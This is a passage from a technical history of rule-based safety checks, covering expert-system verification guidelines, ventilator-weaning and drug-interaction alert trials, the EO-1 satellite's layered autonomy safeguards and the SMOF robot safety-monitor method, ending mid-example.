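After the Response Tree System trials, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute funded a study of how to check expert systems in general. The contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) carried it out, and the commission published the results in eight volumes as *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (NUREG/CR-6316, 1995).

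SAIC first surveyed existing practice by interviewing developers by telephone and visiting sites. It found that checking was much less established for expert systems than for ordinary software. Developers who did check their systems usually relied on "ad hoc testing" after the whole system was finished, when they had already built the rest of it on top of early mistakes.

SAIC next assessed 153 methods for checking conventional software against 52 types of defect. It concluded that these methods worked well for every component of an expert system except the knowledge base, which holds the rules. The inference engine and the display are ordinary programs, so engineers could check them with conventional methods, but the rules also needed the static methods.

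SAIC tested some of those methods in a three-day experiment in which 20 participants inspected two real nuclear expert systems, one that tracked emergency procedures and one that assessed the safety of a plant. Half of the participants had the results of automated checks, and the other half worked by hand. According to Preece, the group with the automated results found almost twice as many planted faults in 18 percent less time, and reported half as many faults that did not exist.

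The groups using tools found 59 percent of the faults with VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, and 69 percent with MetaCheck, which also used engineering information about the systems. MetaCheck was only simulated, so its result suggests what the extra knowledge could add but doesn't show that such a tool could be built. The experiment didn't include running the systems on test cases, so it supports static tools over reading by eye but not over testing.

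The guidelines themselves scale the effort to the risk. The user's manual directs developers to answer three questions:

1. How strict must the checking be, given the system's complexity and how much depends on its being right?
2. What stage has development reached?
3. Which component comes next for testing?

The answers lead to one of 16 packages, each with an ordered set of methods, advice on choosing reviewers and criteria for judging the results. Under this scheme, a program that prints advice about the tank would need less checking than one that moves the valve. The scheme depends on an honest answer to the first question, but the people who answer it are often those who would have to pay for stricter checks.

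### Answers before the deadline

A rule base can pass all these checks and still let the floor flood if the engine takes too long. Ordinary control programs repeat the same calculation in each cycle, so engineers can measure how long it takes. The time needed to match rules is harder to predict because, as PAMELA's developers found, it depends on what is in working memory.

A rule might start a pump if a tank is low, a pump is idle and that pump serves that tank. A simple engine compares every tank with every pump, so going from 10 of each to 100 of each raises the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000. Better engines store the results of earlier comparisons and repeat only those that a new fact affects, but they still slow down when many facts change at once. This tends to happen in emergencies, so the engine may be slowest when a fast response is most important.

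Xie (1991), in *A Rule-Based Approach to Real Time Systems*, gives another reason. The engine may need a chain of several rules to reach a conclusion, and it may have to backtrack, giving up one line of reasoning to try another. Nobody can determine in advance how long the chain will be or how much the engine will backtrack.

Memory management could also cause delays. Many expert-system tools used dialects of Lisp, in which programs constantly create temporary data. A routine called the garbage collector periodically reclaims the memory used by data the program no longer needs, and early collectors could stop everything else while they ran. Even if an engine normally reached Cutoff in a tenth of a second, the tank would overflow if a 45-second pause began just as "level high" arrived. Xie describes the slowdown as a major problem with Lisp and reports Gensym's claim to have overcome it in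 G2. PICON, an earlier system for process plants, ran its Lisp expert system on one processor and used a second to collect data and handle some simple inferences, so a pause in the first did not have to stop the readings.

Neither remedy guarantees an answer by a given time. One way to guarantee this is to restrict the rule language enough that a programmer can prove a maximum delay. Suppose the language allows only a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, so working memory cannot grow, and the engine allocates all its memory in advance, so it needs no garbage collector. Suppose also that each rule can fire at most once per message, which prevents endless loops. If there are 200 rules, and the engine needs at most 2 milliseconds to check them all and carry one out, each message takes at most 200 × 2 milliseconds, or 0.4 seconds.

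These restrictions make the language clumsier. A single rule about any low tank and any idle pump would become 100 separate rules for 10 tanks and 10 pumps. The guarantee also covers only one message at a time. If 300 messages are waiting ahead of "level high", the wait could be two minutes, when only 40 seconds are available. The proof therefore needs either a limit on how fast messages can arrive or a rule that safety messages go to the front of the queue.

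In progressive reasoning, a system always has a coarser answer ready in case the best one takes too long. SRI International used this method in HEXSCON, a controller for military and industrial uses that included responding to several incoming missiles at once. Xie explains that HEXSCON divides its reasoning into levels. Each level gives a better answer than the one below it but takes longer, and the system goes as high as time allows. Ordinary control logic handles many of the simpler decisions. SRI claimed response times of 10 to 100 milliseconds, with room for 5,000 rules on a microcomputer.

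For the tank, the first level might respond to "level high" with "close the inlet" within a few milliseconds. The second might calculate whether the outlet is draining fast enough for the inlet to stay partly open, and the third might rearrange the production orders. If time runs out during the second calculation, the system uses the first answer and closes the inlet, which may stop the production line unnecessarily but keeps the tank from overflowing.

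This works only if the coarse answer is safe and always arrives on time, so the first level still needs a proven time limit. In Xie's version, which she tried on a machine for making contact lenses and on a cart carrying a pendulum, the system refines its answer until time runs out and then sends it. For the tank, it would be safer to close the inlet at once and reopen it if a later answer allows, since a valve that moves at the last second may not close in time. Xie's system also uses rules to determine how much time is available, and a mistake in one of them could set the deadline after the water has reached the rim.

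### Complete, consistent and wrong

The ONCOCIN checker built its tables from the conditions that the rules already mentioned. This was practical, but it meant that the checker could test a rule base for completeness only over those conditions. If no rule mentioned a sensor fault, the table had no column for one, and the checker could not report the gap.

Adding the column doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an engineer repairs the four-row tank table so that exactly one rule applies in each row, then adds the condition "sensor working?", which expands the table to eight rows. The old rules don't include this condition, so they match whether or not the sensor works, and the checker reports every row as covered. But in the four rows where the sensor is broken, the rules open or close the inlet based on a meaningless reading. To correct those rows, someone has to know that a broken sensor changes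 which action is right.

Wrong numbers cause the same difficulty, because a Cutoff rule that acts at 95 percent is as consistent with the other rules as one that acts at 90. Engineers later generated safety rules automatically using model checking, which explores every state that a model of the equipment can reach, but a model containing the wrong level would produce rules with the same error.

Experts may not notice their own mistakes on review. Suppose a contractor cuts an overflow hole in the side of the tank at 88 percent and nobody tells the people who maintain the rules. The rules are still consistent, the table still covers every case, and the engine still closes the inlet well within its deadline, but by then water has already spilled onto the floor. Someone would have to inspect the tank to find the fault.

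## 1990 to 2026: rules that adjust or block medical treatment

Static checks and test cases can show that a rule base behaves as its developers intended, but not that anyone is better off once it has authority. Medical researchers have tested this directly in randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to use the new system or carry on as before. Such trials are rare in the other fields where expert systems have issued commands. They are especially useful in medicine because hospitals often have no safe default, since withholding a drug can do as much harm as giving the wrong one.

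### Safety rules for any treatment

In the 1990s Hammond, Fox and Das, who worked on computer support for cancer care, proposed keeping general safety rules separate from the rules that plan a treatment. A treatment rule might call for a certain drug on the first day of each cycle, whereas a safety rule mentions no particular drug or disease. One safety rule can be paraphrased as "IF a planned action can cause a hazard, and a second action can prevent that hazard, THEN carry out the second action first."

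In a hypothetical case, a doctor orders six cycles of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys. The patient already has an infection, and another doctor wants to treat it with the antibiotic gentamicin.

| General rule | Effect on the cisplatin order |
|---|---|
| Anticipate: act in advance against a known hazard | Adds fluids through a drip to protect the kidneys |
| Schedule: time actions for the most benefit and least harm | Starts the fluids before the cisplatin |
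| Avoid: do not combine actions that worsen the same hazard | Blocks gentamicin, which can also damage the kidneys |
| Monitor: watch for early signs of the hazard | Orders a test before each cycle for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail |
| React: respond to a hazard when it appears, even against the plan | Holds the third cycle because creatinine has doubled, and calls the oncologist |

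The third dose is still due on the planned date, but the last rule holds it because that rule depends on the creatinine result, not the treatment plan.

This separation makes the rules easier to maintain. If the hospital adopts another drug that harms the kidneys, someone records that fact once, and all five rules apply to the new drug. If every treatment plan had its own kidney checks, the writer of a new plan could forget one. But the general rules depend on the recorded facts, so if nobody has recorded that gentamicin harms the kidneys, no rule blocks it.

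Unlike ELEKTRA's safety rules, which could only block a command, the rules in the table can also add treatment, which has its own hazards. For example, the extra fluids could overload a patient with a weak heart. The program would then have to check the added treatment against the safety rules too. If every available option breaks a rule, a doctor has to decide which hazard is worse.

Hospital staff already do some of these checks by hand. *Electronic ordering and the management of treatment interdependencies*, a study of children's chemotherapy, describes nurses who compared each dose with the written protocol. They continued after the hospital introduced electronic ordering, even though its preset templates should have produced matching orders. Staff also did not start the next cycle until the child had recovered. One doctor recalled orders that looked fine on the screen until a nurse pointed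 out that a drug was out of sequence.

### SmartCare/PS: small steps in closed loop

VM had only advised on ventilator settings. The French project that Dojat described in 1992 let rules change the settings directly, and it led to SmartCare/PS, a commercial system for ventilators made by the German company Dräger. The system handles weaning, the gradual return of the work of breathing from the machine to the patient. Weaning takes up about 40 percent of all the time patients spend on a ventilator, according to *Wean Earlier and Automatically with New technology (the WEAN study)* (Burns, Meade and colleagues, 2009). Weaning too quickly exhausts the patient, but weaning too slowly prolongs ventilation, which makes pneumonia and weak breathing muscles more likely.

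SmartCare/PS controls one setting, called pressure support. Each time the patient starts a breath, the ventilator adds a set amount of pressure to help fill the lungs. Clinicians measure it in centimetres of water (cmH2O), the height of a column of water that the pressure would hold up. The rules run in a repeating cycle:

1. The system averages three measurements over two to five minutes: the number of breaths per minute, the volume of each breath, and the carbon dioxide in the air the patient breathes out.
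2. It assigns the patient to one of eight categories, such as normal ventilation or central hypoventilation, in which the brain is not driving the breathing strongly enough.
3. It raises the pressure, lowers it or leaves it alone. A change is normally 2 or 4 cmH2O.
4. Once the pressure is low enough and the category is still normal, it watches the patient for between 30 minutes and two hours at that level.
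5. If the patient copes, it displays a message that the patient is ready to come off the ventilator.

The limits of normal ventilation depend on facts that staff enter at the start.

| Measurement | Usual limit | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 15 to 30 | Up to 34 with a neurological disorder |
| Volume of each breath | At least 300 ml | At least 250 ml for a patient under 55 kg |
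| Carbon dioxide breathed out | Below 55 mmHg | Below 65 mmHg with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease |

Burns and colleagues give these figures. *A randomised, controlled trial of conventional versus automated weaning from mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Presneill and colleagues, 2008) gives 12 breaths per minute as the lower limit.

Suppose a patient who weighs 70 kg receives 16 cmH2O of support and takes 22 breaths a minute of 420 ml each, with carbon dioxide at 44 mmHg. All three measurements are normal, so the system lowers the pressure to 14. A few minutes later the patient is taking 33 breaths a minute, each shallower than before, and the system raises the pressure again. If the first step was a mistake, it did little harm, because it was small and the next measurement revealed it. EPAK's operators tried small changes first for the same reason.

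SmartCare/PS only recommends the final step, taking out the breathing tube, because it is a large change and putting the tube back is risky. A physician decides after checking other things, such as whether the patient is awake enough to keep the airway open. The designers let the rules act on their own only for steps that can be corrected after the next measurement. IBM's table of certified commands had made a similar distinction.

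### What the rules cannot see

The three measurements do not include blood oxygen. Clinicians still set the proportion of oxygen in the air supply and the pressure that stays in the lungs between breaths. A patient's blood oxygen could therefore fall while SmartCare/PS classified the breathing as normal and kept reducing its support. Detecting this drop requires a separate oxygen monitor and someone who responds to it.

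The facts that staff enter can also go out of date. In the trial by Rose and colleagues, the lowest pressure was 7 cmH2O for a patient with a tube through the mouth or nose and 5 cmH2O for one with a tracheostomy, a tube through the front of the neck. If a surgeon performed a tracheostomy and nobody updated the entry, the system would test the patient at 7 instead of 5, which would make the test slightly too easy. This is the same stale-fact problem as in the water tank example, and here a person has to correct it. Burns and colleagues required staff in their trial to re-enter the data after a tracheostomy.

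Pressure support does not work during apnoea, a pause in breathing, because the ventilator assists only breaths that the patient starts. Raising the pressure does not help. The ventilator therefore needs a backup that delivers breaths on a schedule, even if the weaning rules have stopped running. Rose and colleagues made repeated apnoea a reason to end the weaning attempt and return the patient to scheduled breaths.

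Missing data call for a milder response. A nurse who disconnects the tube to clear mucus interrupts the carbon dioxide reading for a minute or so. If the rules treated the gap as a reading of zero, they might cut the support as if the patient were breathing far too much. The safest response is usually to hold the last pressure and sound an alarm if the reading doesn't return. Holding it for hours would be a mistake, since the patient may need more help by then.

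In the trials, clinicians also decided which patients the system could treat. Rose and colleagues admitted only patients who had spent more than 24 hours on full ventilation, had acceptable oxygen, blood pressure and temperature, and were not due for surgery or a move within two hours. Each patient then had to breathe for 30 minutes with at most 20 cmH2O of support. Clinicians checked these conditions, which served as an interlock on the whole system, because SmartCare/PS measured few of them.

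Burns and colleagues set conditions for taking a patient off the system. One, which JESQ lacked, was reaching an inspiratory pressure of 35 cmH2O three or more times in an hour despite treatment such as clearing the airway. Repeatedly reaching that limit suggests that the treatment isn't working and that a person should look for another cause. Another condition was an alarm for central hypoventilation.

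### Faster in Europe, no faster in Melbourne

Two early trials of SmartCare/PS had different results. *A multicenter randomized trial of computer-driven protocolized weaning from mechanical ventilation* (Lellouche, Mancebo and colleagues, 2006) compared it with weaning by physicians in five European intensive care units. Rose and colleagues compared it with usual care at the Royal Melbourne Hospital. The table gives median times from the start of the trial until staff successfully removed the breathing tube.

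| | Europe | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 144 | 102 |
| Usual care | Physicians using local guidelines | Specialist nurses, one for each patient |
| Weaning with SmartCare/PS | 3 days | 43 hours |
| Weaning with usual care | 5 days | 40 hours |
| Statistical result | Unlikely to be chance (P = 0.01) | No clear difference (P = 0.6) |

In Europe, the median stay in intensive care also fell, from 15.5 to 12 days according to Burns and colleagues. Rose and colleagues report that complications of ventilation were no more common with the system. This was a good result for a closed-loop rule base, although one of the trial's investigators, Dojat, had developed the earlier French system.

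The most likely explanation for the difference between the European and Melbourne results is the usual care that SmartCare/PS was compared with. In the European units, clinicians in the comparison group checked whether a patient was ready to come off the ventilator once a day at one site and two or three times a day at the others, so a program that checked every few minutes could detect this much sooner. The Melbourne nurses could check whenever they liked, and 70 percent of them had a graduate qualification in critical care. Patients on usual care in Melbourne came off the ventilator sooner than those on SmartCare/PS in Europe.

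The patients also differed. Those in Melbourne were younger, more of them had injuries, and none had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which makes weaning difficult. Rose and colleagues suggest that the system may help most with patients who are hard to wean. Both explanations could be true, and neither trial can separate them.

The Melbourne figures also show that much of the delay had causes that faster rules could not have removed. After a patient first met the criteria for coming off the ventilator, the median wait for the decision to remove the tube was 19 hours with SmartCare/PS and 31 hours with usual care. Some patients waited because they were not awake enough. For seven patients on SmartCare/PS and six on usual care, the delay was organisational. For example, the unit's policy required senior staff with long experience of inserting breathing tubes, and they were not always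 available.

SmartCare/PS changed the pressure a median of 34 times per patient, compared with 7 for the nurses, but was not clearly faster. About 14 percent of its patients breathed so irregularly that the system repeatedly raised the pressure to high levels, and clinicians judged the system unsuitable for them. These patients needed a human override even though they had met the entry conditions.

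The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on speed. In Melbourne, staff had to put the tube back within 48 hours for five patients on SmartCare/PS and six on usual care. But five SmartCare/PS patients died before staff had successfully removed the tube, and no usual-care patients did (P = 0.06). Rose and colleagues call the two figures similar. The difference in deaths could easily be chance among 102 very ill patients, and nothing in the trial ties the deaths to the ventilator settings. Still, a trial this small can't rule out a real difference, so it doesn't prove that the system is safe.

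Later trials partly repeated the pattern. *Spontaneous breathing trial reduces mechanical ventilation weaning when compared with SmartCare™ ventilation* (Taniguchi, Timenetsky and colleagues, 2013) compared the system with a simple routine at the Albert Einstein Jewish Hospital in São Paulo. Staff checked each patient every day, tested the breathing of those who seemed ready, and removed the tube if the patient tolerated the test. Weaning was shorter with this routine than with SmartCare/PS. Reviewers who pooled trials of several automated systems concluded that automation may shorten weaning, total ventilation and the stay in intensive care, and that it reduced the number of very long ventilations. They also found that results varied widely between trials, and called for a large trial at many hospitals. Because the units differed so much, the average result is a poor guide for any one of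 them. A hospital with few nurses at night would probably benefit more than one like the Royal Melbourne.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of closed-loop control. A unit that adopts SmartCare/PS gets frequent measurement, consistent rules and automatic action at once, and the first two might account for most of the benefit. In 2020 Vizcaychipi, Martins and colleagues published the plan of a trial, *Intensive Care Weaning (iCareWean) protocol on weaning from mechanical ventilation*, that tests an open-loop (advisory) system against routine care. If advice alone shortens weaning as much as closed-loop control does, there is less reason to automate changes to the ventilator settings.

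### A block on two drugs

Rules in hospital ordering software leave treatment to the clinician and intervene only when an order is dangerous. Early versions only displayed a warning, and most had modest effects because prescribers seldom responded, according to Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. An obvious remedy is to make the warning harder to ignore.

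Penn Medicine distinguishes three strengths of stop for medical orders. A soft stop displays an alert but allows the order, while a hard stop blocks it. A nearly hard stop also blocks the order, but a clinician can override it by confirming that the patient needs the drug, and the designers deliberately make the override awkward to use. Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly hard stop in a randomised trial and published the results in September 2010.

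The researchers chose two drugs known to be dangerous together. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take it. If a clinician in the test group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, the system displayed a message that it could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get around this by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by telephoning the pharmacist. In the comparison group, a pharmacist called the prescriber about such orders, as was already the hospital's practice.

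The trial began in August 2006 with 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals. An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of it.

| | Nearly hard stop | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2 percent) | 20 (13.5 percent) |
| Patients with a clinically important delay in treatment | 4 | None reported |

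By this measure the block was about four times as effective as existing practice. The university's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial in February 2007 because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it at once, two with warfarin and two with the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm.

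If clinicians facing the block had behaved like the comparison group, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended without a new order. The actual number was 111, so the block changed roughly 85 orders, with one known delay for every 21 changed. The trial did not show how many episodes of bleeding the other changes prevented, so it is unknown whether the block did more good than harm.

The measure of success also hides the problem, because a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed would count as a success, just like one who dropped a dangerous order. A trial that recorded only responses to alerts would have shown an excellent result.

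According to HealthExec, the ethics board had first objected to the trial because its members thought the block so obviously useful that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical. They asked for monitoring in case patients were hurt, and that monitoring found delays among patients whose clinicians had the block. Strom concluded that software of this kind is an intervention with side effects and needs testing like a drug. The case supports him well, since neither the developers nor the board had predicted which group would be harmed.

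The designers had anticipated one good reason to give both drugs and written an exemption for it. Other patients could still need both, and their clinicians could get the order through only by telephone. Each further exemption would prevent some delays, but a clinician in a hurry could also claim it falsely, because the program could not check whether the stated reason was true.

### When clinicians override a softer alert

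Soft stops rarely delay treatment, because clinicians usually click past them. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites override rates of up to 90 percent and links them to poor screen design, disagreements between drug databases and alerts with little clinical relevance. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at one hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of the 7,098 interaction alerts they received in 2020, about 92 percent.

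The reasons physicians entered for their overrides suggest that some still read the alerts, unlike chemical plant operators with nuisance alarms. The most common reason, at 33 percent, was that the physician would monitor the patient as the alert recommended, and another 27 percent said they would adjust the dose as recommended. The hospital's software therefore counted an order as an override even when the physician kept the drug but followed the alert's advice. Some physicians may have picked the first reason on the list to close the window. A reviewer has to read the patient's record to determine whether the monitoring took place and whether the drug was a sensible choice, because the override rate measures neither.

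Clinicians seem to override alerts less often when the alerts use more information about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Each alert went to a clinician whose patient had a gene variant that slows the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37 percent of the alerts, a much lower rate than in Medina, though the comparison is loose because the hospitals, drugs and hazards differ.

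In the same figures, clinicians overrode 60 percent of the alerts if the patient had taken such a painkiller before, while the rate for all other patients works out at 4 percent. That difference would not appear if clinicians were clicking without reading. They seem to have reasoned that a drug the patient had already tolerated was probably safe. Researchers have used the same reasoning to improve alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* searches past records for patients who had already received the drug that triggered an allergy warning.

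Past tolerance is good evidence that a patient isn't allergic to a drug, but weaker evidence that the drug won't cause harm that builds up slowly. A patient who took a painkiller for three days without trouble may still bleed after taking it for three months. Some of those 60 percent of overrides could therefore have been wrong, even though the reason for them looked sensible at the time.

### Twelve thousand orders

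Most alerts can be needless even if the rule behind them is fairly accurate, because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose clinicians enter 12,000 orders and 1 percent of them are dangerous. A rule that catches 90 percent of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones would produce 108 correct alerts and 1,188 needless ones.

- Dangerous orders flagged: 0.90 × 120 = 108
- Safe orders flagged: 0.10 × 11,880 = 1,188
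- Share of alerts that are right: 108 ÷ (108 + 1,188) = 1/12, or about 8 percent

A clinician with perfect judgment would override 11 of every 12 alerts, or 92 percent. Clinicians at the hospital in Medina overrode the same share, but they could have done so by dismissing alerts at random.

| What happens to the alerts | Dangerous orders that go through | Safe orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No alert system | 120 | 0 |
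| Hard stop with no override | 12 | 1,188 |
| Clinicians override exactly the needless alerts | 12 | 0 |
| Clinicians override 11 in 12 at random | 111 | 99 |

The last two rows have the same override rate, but more than nine times as many dangerous orders get through in one as in the other. A hospital choosing between a soft stop and a hard stop needs to know which row it is closer to.

The hard stop doesn't rely on clinicians' judgment, but it stops 1,188 orders needlessly. It delays 11 safe orders for each dangerous one it catches, so it is worthwhile only if a dangerous order does, on average, more than 11 times as much harm as a delay. This is easy to argue for a tenfold overdose of a toxic cancer drug, but it probably isn't true for a moderate drug interaction in a patient who needs treatment today. If only one order in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in 112 of the same rule's alerts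 would be correct, and a dangerous order would have to do more than 111 times as much harm as a delay to justify the rule.

Better information about the patient can improve these odds, but usually makes the rule miss more dangerous orders. Suppose an added condition cuts the share of safe orders flagged from 10 percent to 1 percent, but also lowers the share of dangerous orders caught from 90 to 80 percent. Needless alerts fall from 1,188 to about 119, and nearly half of the remaining alerts are right, but the rule misses 24 dangerous orders instead of 12. If clinicians had been dismissing alerts at random and now read every one, the number of dangerous orders that go through could still fall from 111 to 24. If they had already been reading every alert carefully, that number would double from 12 to 24.

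## 2000 to 2026: rule monitors around planners and learned controllers

Hospital ordering software checked the decisions of clinicians, who could explain why a patient needed a drug. From about 2000, engineers also put rules around software whose choices nobody could test completely in advance. This included planning software, which works out its own sequence of actions to reach a goal, and machine-learned software, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions that people wrote. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that engineers can verify most rule-based and other symbolic software by standard methods, but not machine-learned software. That is a good reason to let the less predictable component choose actions and use rules to check them.

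### A satellite that planned its own work

NASA launched the Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite in 2000. According to *A Farewell to EO-1* (Patel, 2017), staff normally chose each scene one to two weeks ahead, and flight engineers then needed 67 steps to acquire the image. A flood could be over by then, so NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that searched new images for events such as lava flows and scheduled another image of the same place. The software had to work unsupervised most of the time because the satellite was in contact with the ground for only about ten minutes at a time, a few times a day.

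Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, describe three layers of software between a request for an image and the satellite's hardware:

1. The planner, CASPER, built a schedule of activities for the coming orbits. It took tens of minutes to respond to a change.
2. The executive, SCL, turned each activity into detailed commands and checked the satellite's condition before sending each one. It responded within seconds.
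3. The flight software operated the hardware. Its fault protection rejected dangerous commands from any source. If the satellite was already in danger, it ran a fixed sequence that shut down non-essential equipment and turned the craft to collect as much solar power as possible.

The executive, which was the rule-based layer, combined scripts with production rules. JESQ had used such rules to choose how to respond to a shortage, but here the planner made most of the choices and the rules mainly checked them.

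Operators on the ground could also override the planner and executive by closing the one gateway that carried all commands from both. The new software ran on the data recorder's processor instead of the main computer, so if it crashed, the flight software would keep running. IBM had separated YES/MVS from its mainframe for the same reason.

### The same hazard, checked four times

Before the first flight test, experts on each part of the satellite listed ways in which the new software could damage it. The team then added every safeguard it could build with reasonable effort. Tran and colleagues published the safeguards for two of these hazards.

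| Who or what checks | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument faces the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | Look for an "off" command within the time limit after every "on" | Check the satellite's orientation whenever a cover is open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Turns the instrument off if it has been on too long | Blocks a turn if a cover is open |
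| Fault protection | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in its safe state if a cover is open near the sun |

The time limit was 19 minutes for the Hyperion instrument and 60 for the other imager. Fault protection alone should have prevented both kinds of damage, but Tran and colleagues did not consider it foolproof and did not want to test it with a real hazard.

The four checks were not necessarily independent. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) explains that the team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model of the satellite. This kept the planner and executive consistent, but it also copied any mistake in the model into the check meant to catch it.

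One of their printed examples shows how easily this could happen. According to their text and the code comments, the cover of the Hyperion instrument must be open during calibration, but the planner's model and the check generated from it both require the cover to be closed. The mistake may well be in the comments. But if the model were wrong, the planner would schedule the calibration with the cover in the wrong position, and the executive would approve it.

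Even when the planner and the executive use the same rule, the executive can catch a change in the satellite because it reads the latest data, while the planner works from a prediction that may be hours old. If a cover sticks after the planner has finished, for example, the executive can block the next command. The fault protection was probably the most independent layer, because other engineers had written and tested it before the new software existed.

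The executive could not check everything in time because data about the satellite reached it at a varying rate, according to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*. For several time-critical commands, the team left out all of the executive's checks, so it sent them without knowing whether the satellite was ready. Fault protection still covered these commands, but the executive added little protection of its own.

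Ground testing could not make up for missing checks. The team described each test by 38 parameters, such as the position of a cover or the time of an eclipse. Even two values for each parameter would give 2³⁸ combinations, or about 270 billion. At two hours a test, the team had time for about 2,400. It therefore varied one parameter at a time around a normal mission, planned a reduced set of tests for pairs of parameters, and added random variations.

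### Four anomalies in orbit

JPL counted about 25 anomalies by July 2005, and the satellite lost an image in four of them. Incorrect models of the satellite were the most common cause. Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies in detail.

| Date | Cause | Response | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | A timing bug made a successful image-processing step look like a failure | The executive blocked the next step, and the planner cancelled a later one | Tran and colleagues suggest checking more than one indicator |
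| July 2004 | A rule required the radio's voltage to be correct before switching it on, but the reading was valid only once it was on | The executive did not start the transmission and refused to erase the stored images | The team removed the rule |
| January 2005 | Operators switched the radio on for an unscheduled contact | The planner cancelled the next scheduled contact and did not restore it | The team removed the constraint |
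| February 2005 | A busy processor delayed the report that a cover had closed | The executive sent the "close" command again | Tran and colleagues suggest checking a second indicator |

The first three were needless stops, and the fourth was a harmless repetition. Tran and colleagues argue that the April anomaly demonstrated the value of the layers. By the time the apparent failure was detected, the planner had already committed to the next step and could not withdraw it, so only the faster executive could stop that step. The anomaly does show that the block worked, but the block prevented no harm because the image processing had actually succeeded.

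In July the executive wrongly stopped the transmission, but it correctly blocked the deletion of the images, because nobody had received them yet. Operators noticed the warning and sent the images manually. The faulty rule had passed every ground test because the test equipment had no radio, and the simulator always supplied the voltage of a radio that was already on.

The team solved two of the four problems by removing a check, which was reasonable because neither check protected the satellite from damage. But a team under pressure could remove the wrong check, because needless stops are visible and annoying and the hazard a check guards against may be one nobody has seen. The January anomaly shows a familiar conflict between operators and an automatic system. The operators had changed the radio's state for good reasons, and the planner treated the change as a fault in its schedule. Klein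 had avoided this problem in JESQ by recording which changes the program itself had made.

No rule stopped a dangerous command in any of the four cases. The satellite worked until it ran out of fuel in 2017, so the autonomy software did not destroy it. However, the published flight record gives much better evidence about needless stops than about the hazards the layers prevented.

### From checking requests to checking the robot

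In the early 2000s, researchers at LAAS, a French national laboratory in Toulouse, built a similar check into mobile robots. Their request checker sat between the software that planned a robot's actions and the modules that operated its hardware. It tracked the requests already running and checked whether each new one would create a forbidden combination.

Suppose a robot must not move its camera mast while driving. If the planner requests a mast movement during a drive, the checker can reject the request or stop the drive first. A list of permitted commands like the one in YES/MVS would not prevent the mast from moving during a drive.

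Checking a planner's requests has a limit, because the robot may not do what the planner requested. A robot that receives a permitted request to drive slowly can still speed up on a ramp. A later LAAS project therefore focused on monitors that measure the robot's physical state and intervene when it approaches danger. LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* explains that engineers had usually written the rules for such monitors case by case. Many monitors also had only one response, such as cutting the power irreversibly. The laboratory wanted a systematic way to find the rules and a wider choice of temporary interventions.

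The result was SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework. Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018), in *SMOF*, base it on a safety margin, a band of states between normal operation and danger in which the monitor still has time to act. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers carry out a hazard analysis, asking of each part of the robot's task what would happen if it came too early, too late, too fast or not at all. They express each hazard as a condition that must never occur.
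2. They describe what the monitor can measure and which interventions it has, including when each intervention is possible and what it does.
3. The tool finds the alert states, from which the robot could pass directly into a catastrophic state.
4. The tool searches for a set of interventions, one choice for each alert state, that keeps the robot out of danger without making it useless. It tests candidates with the model checker NuSMV.

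### A worked example: speed and arm

One case study involved a robot arm on a moving platform. The arm must not be extended while the platform is moving above a certain speed, because it might hit somebody or tip the robot over. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose the platform's maximum speed with the arm extended is 0.5 metres per second. The monitor measures the speed every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act, and the platform can gain at most 0.3 metres per second every second. In those 0.3 seconds, the speed could therefore rise by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 metres per second. If the monitor starts braking at 0.4, leaving a safety margin of 0.1, the platform reaches at most 0.49 metres per second.

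The monitor has to distinguish six states.

| Speed (metres per second) | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Normal | Normal |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Alert | Alert |
| Above 0.5 | Alert | Catastrophic |

The state with the folded arm at 0.4 to 0.5 is an alert state because the platform could speed up and the arm could extend at almost the same time.

A monitor that can only brake works when the arm is extended and the speed enters the margin. But if the arm is folded and the speed is already above 0.5, braking comes too late, because the arm could extend before the platform has slowed down. To be safe, the monitor has to brake at 0.4 even when the arm is folded, so the platform can never exceed 0.5 and must cross the factory slowly.

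Now add a second intervention, which locks a folded arm in place, and assume that it acts as quickly as the brakes. The monitor can use different interventions in different alert states:

- Arm extended, 0.4 to 0.5: brake.
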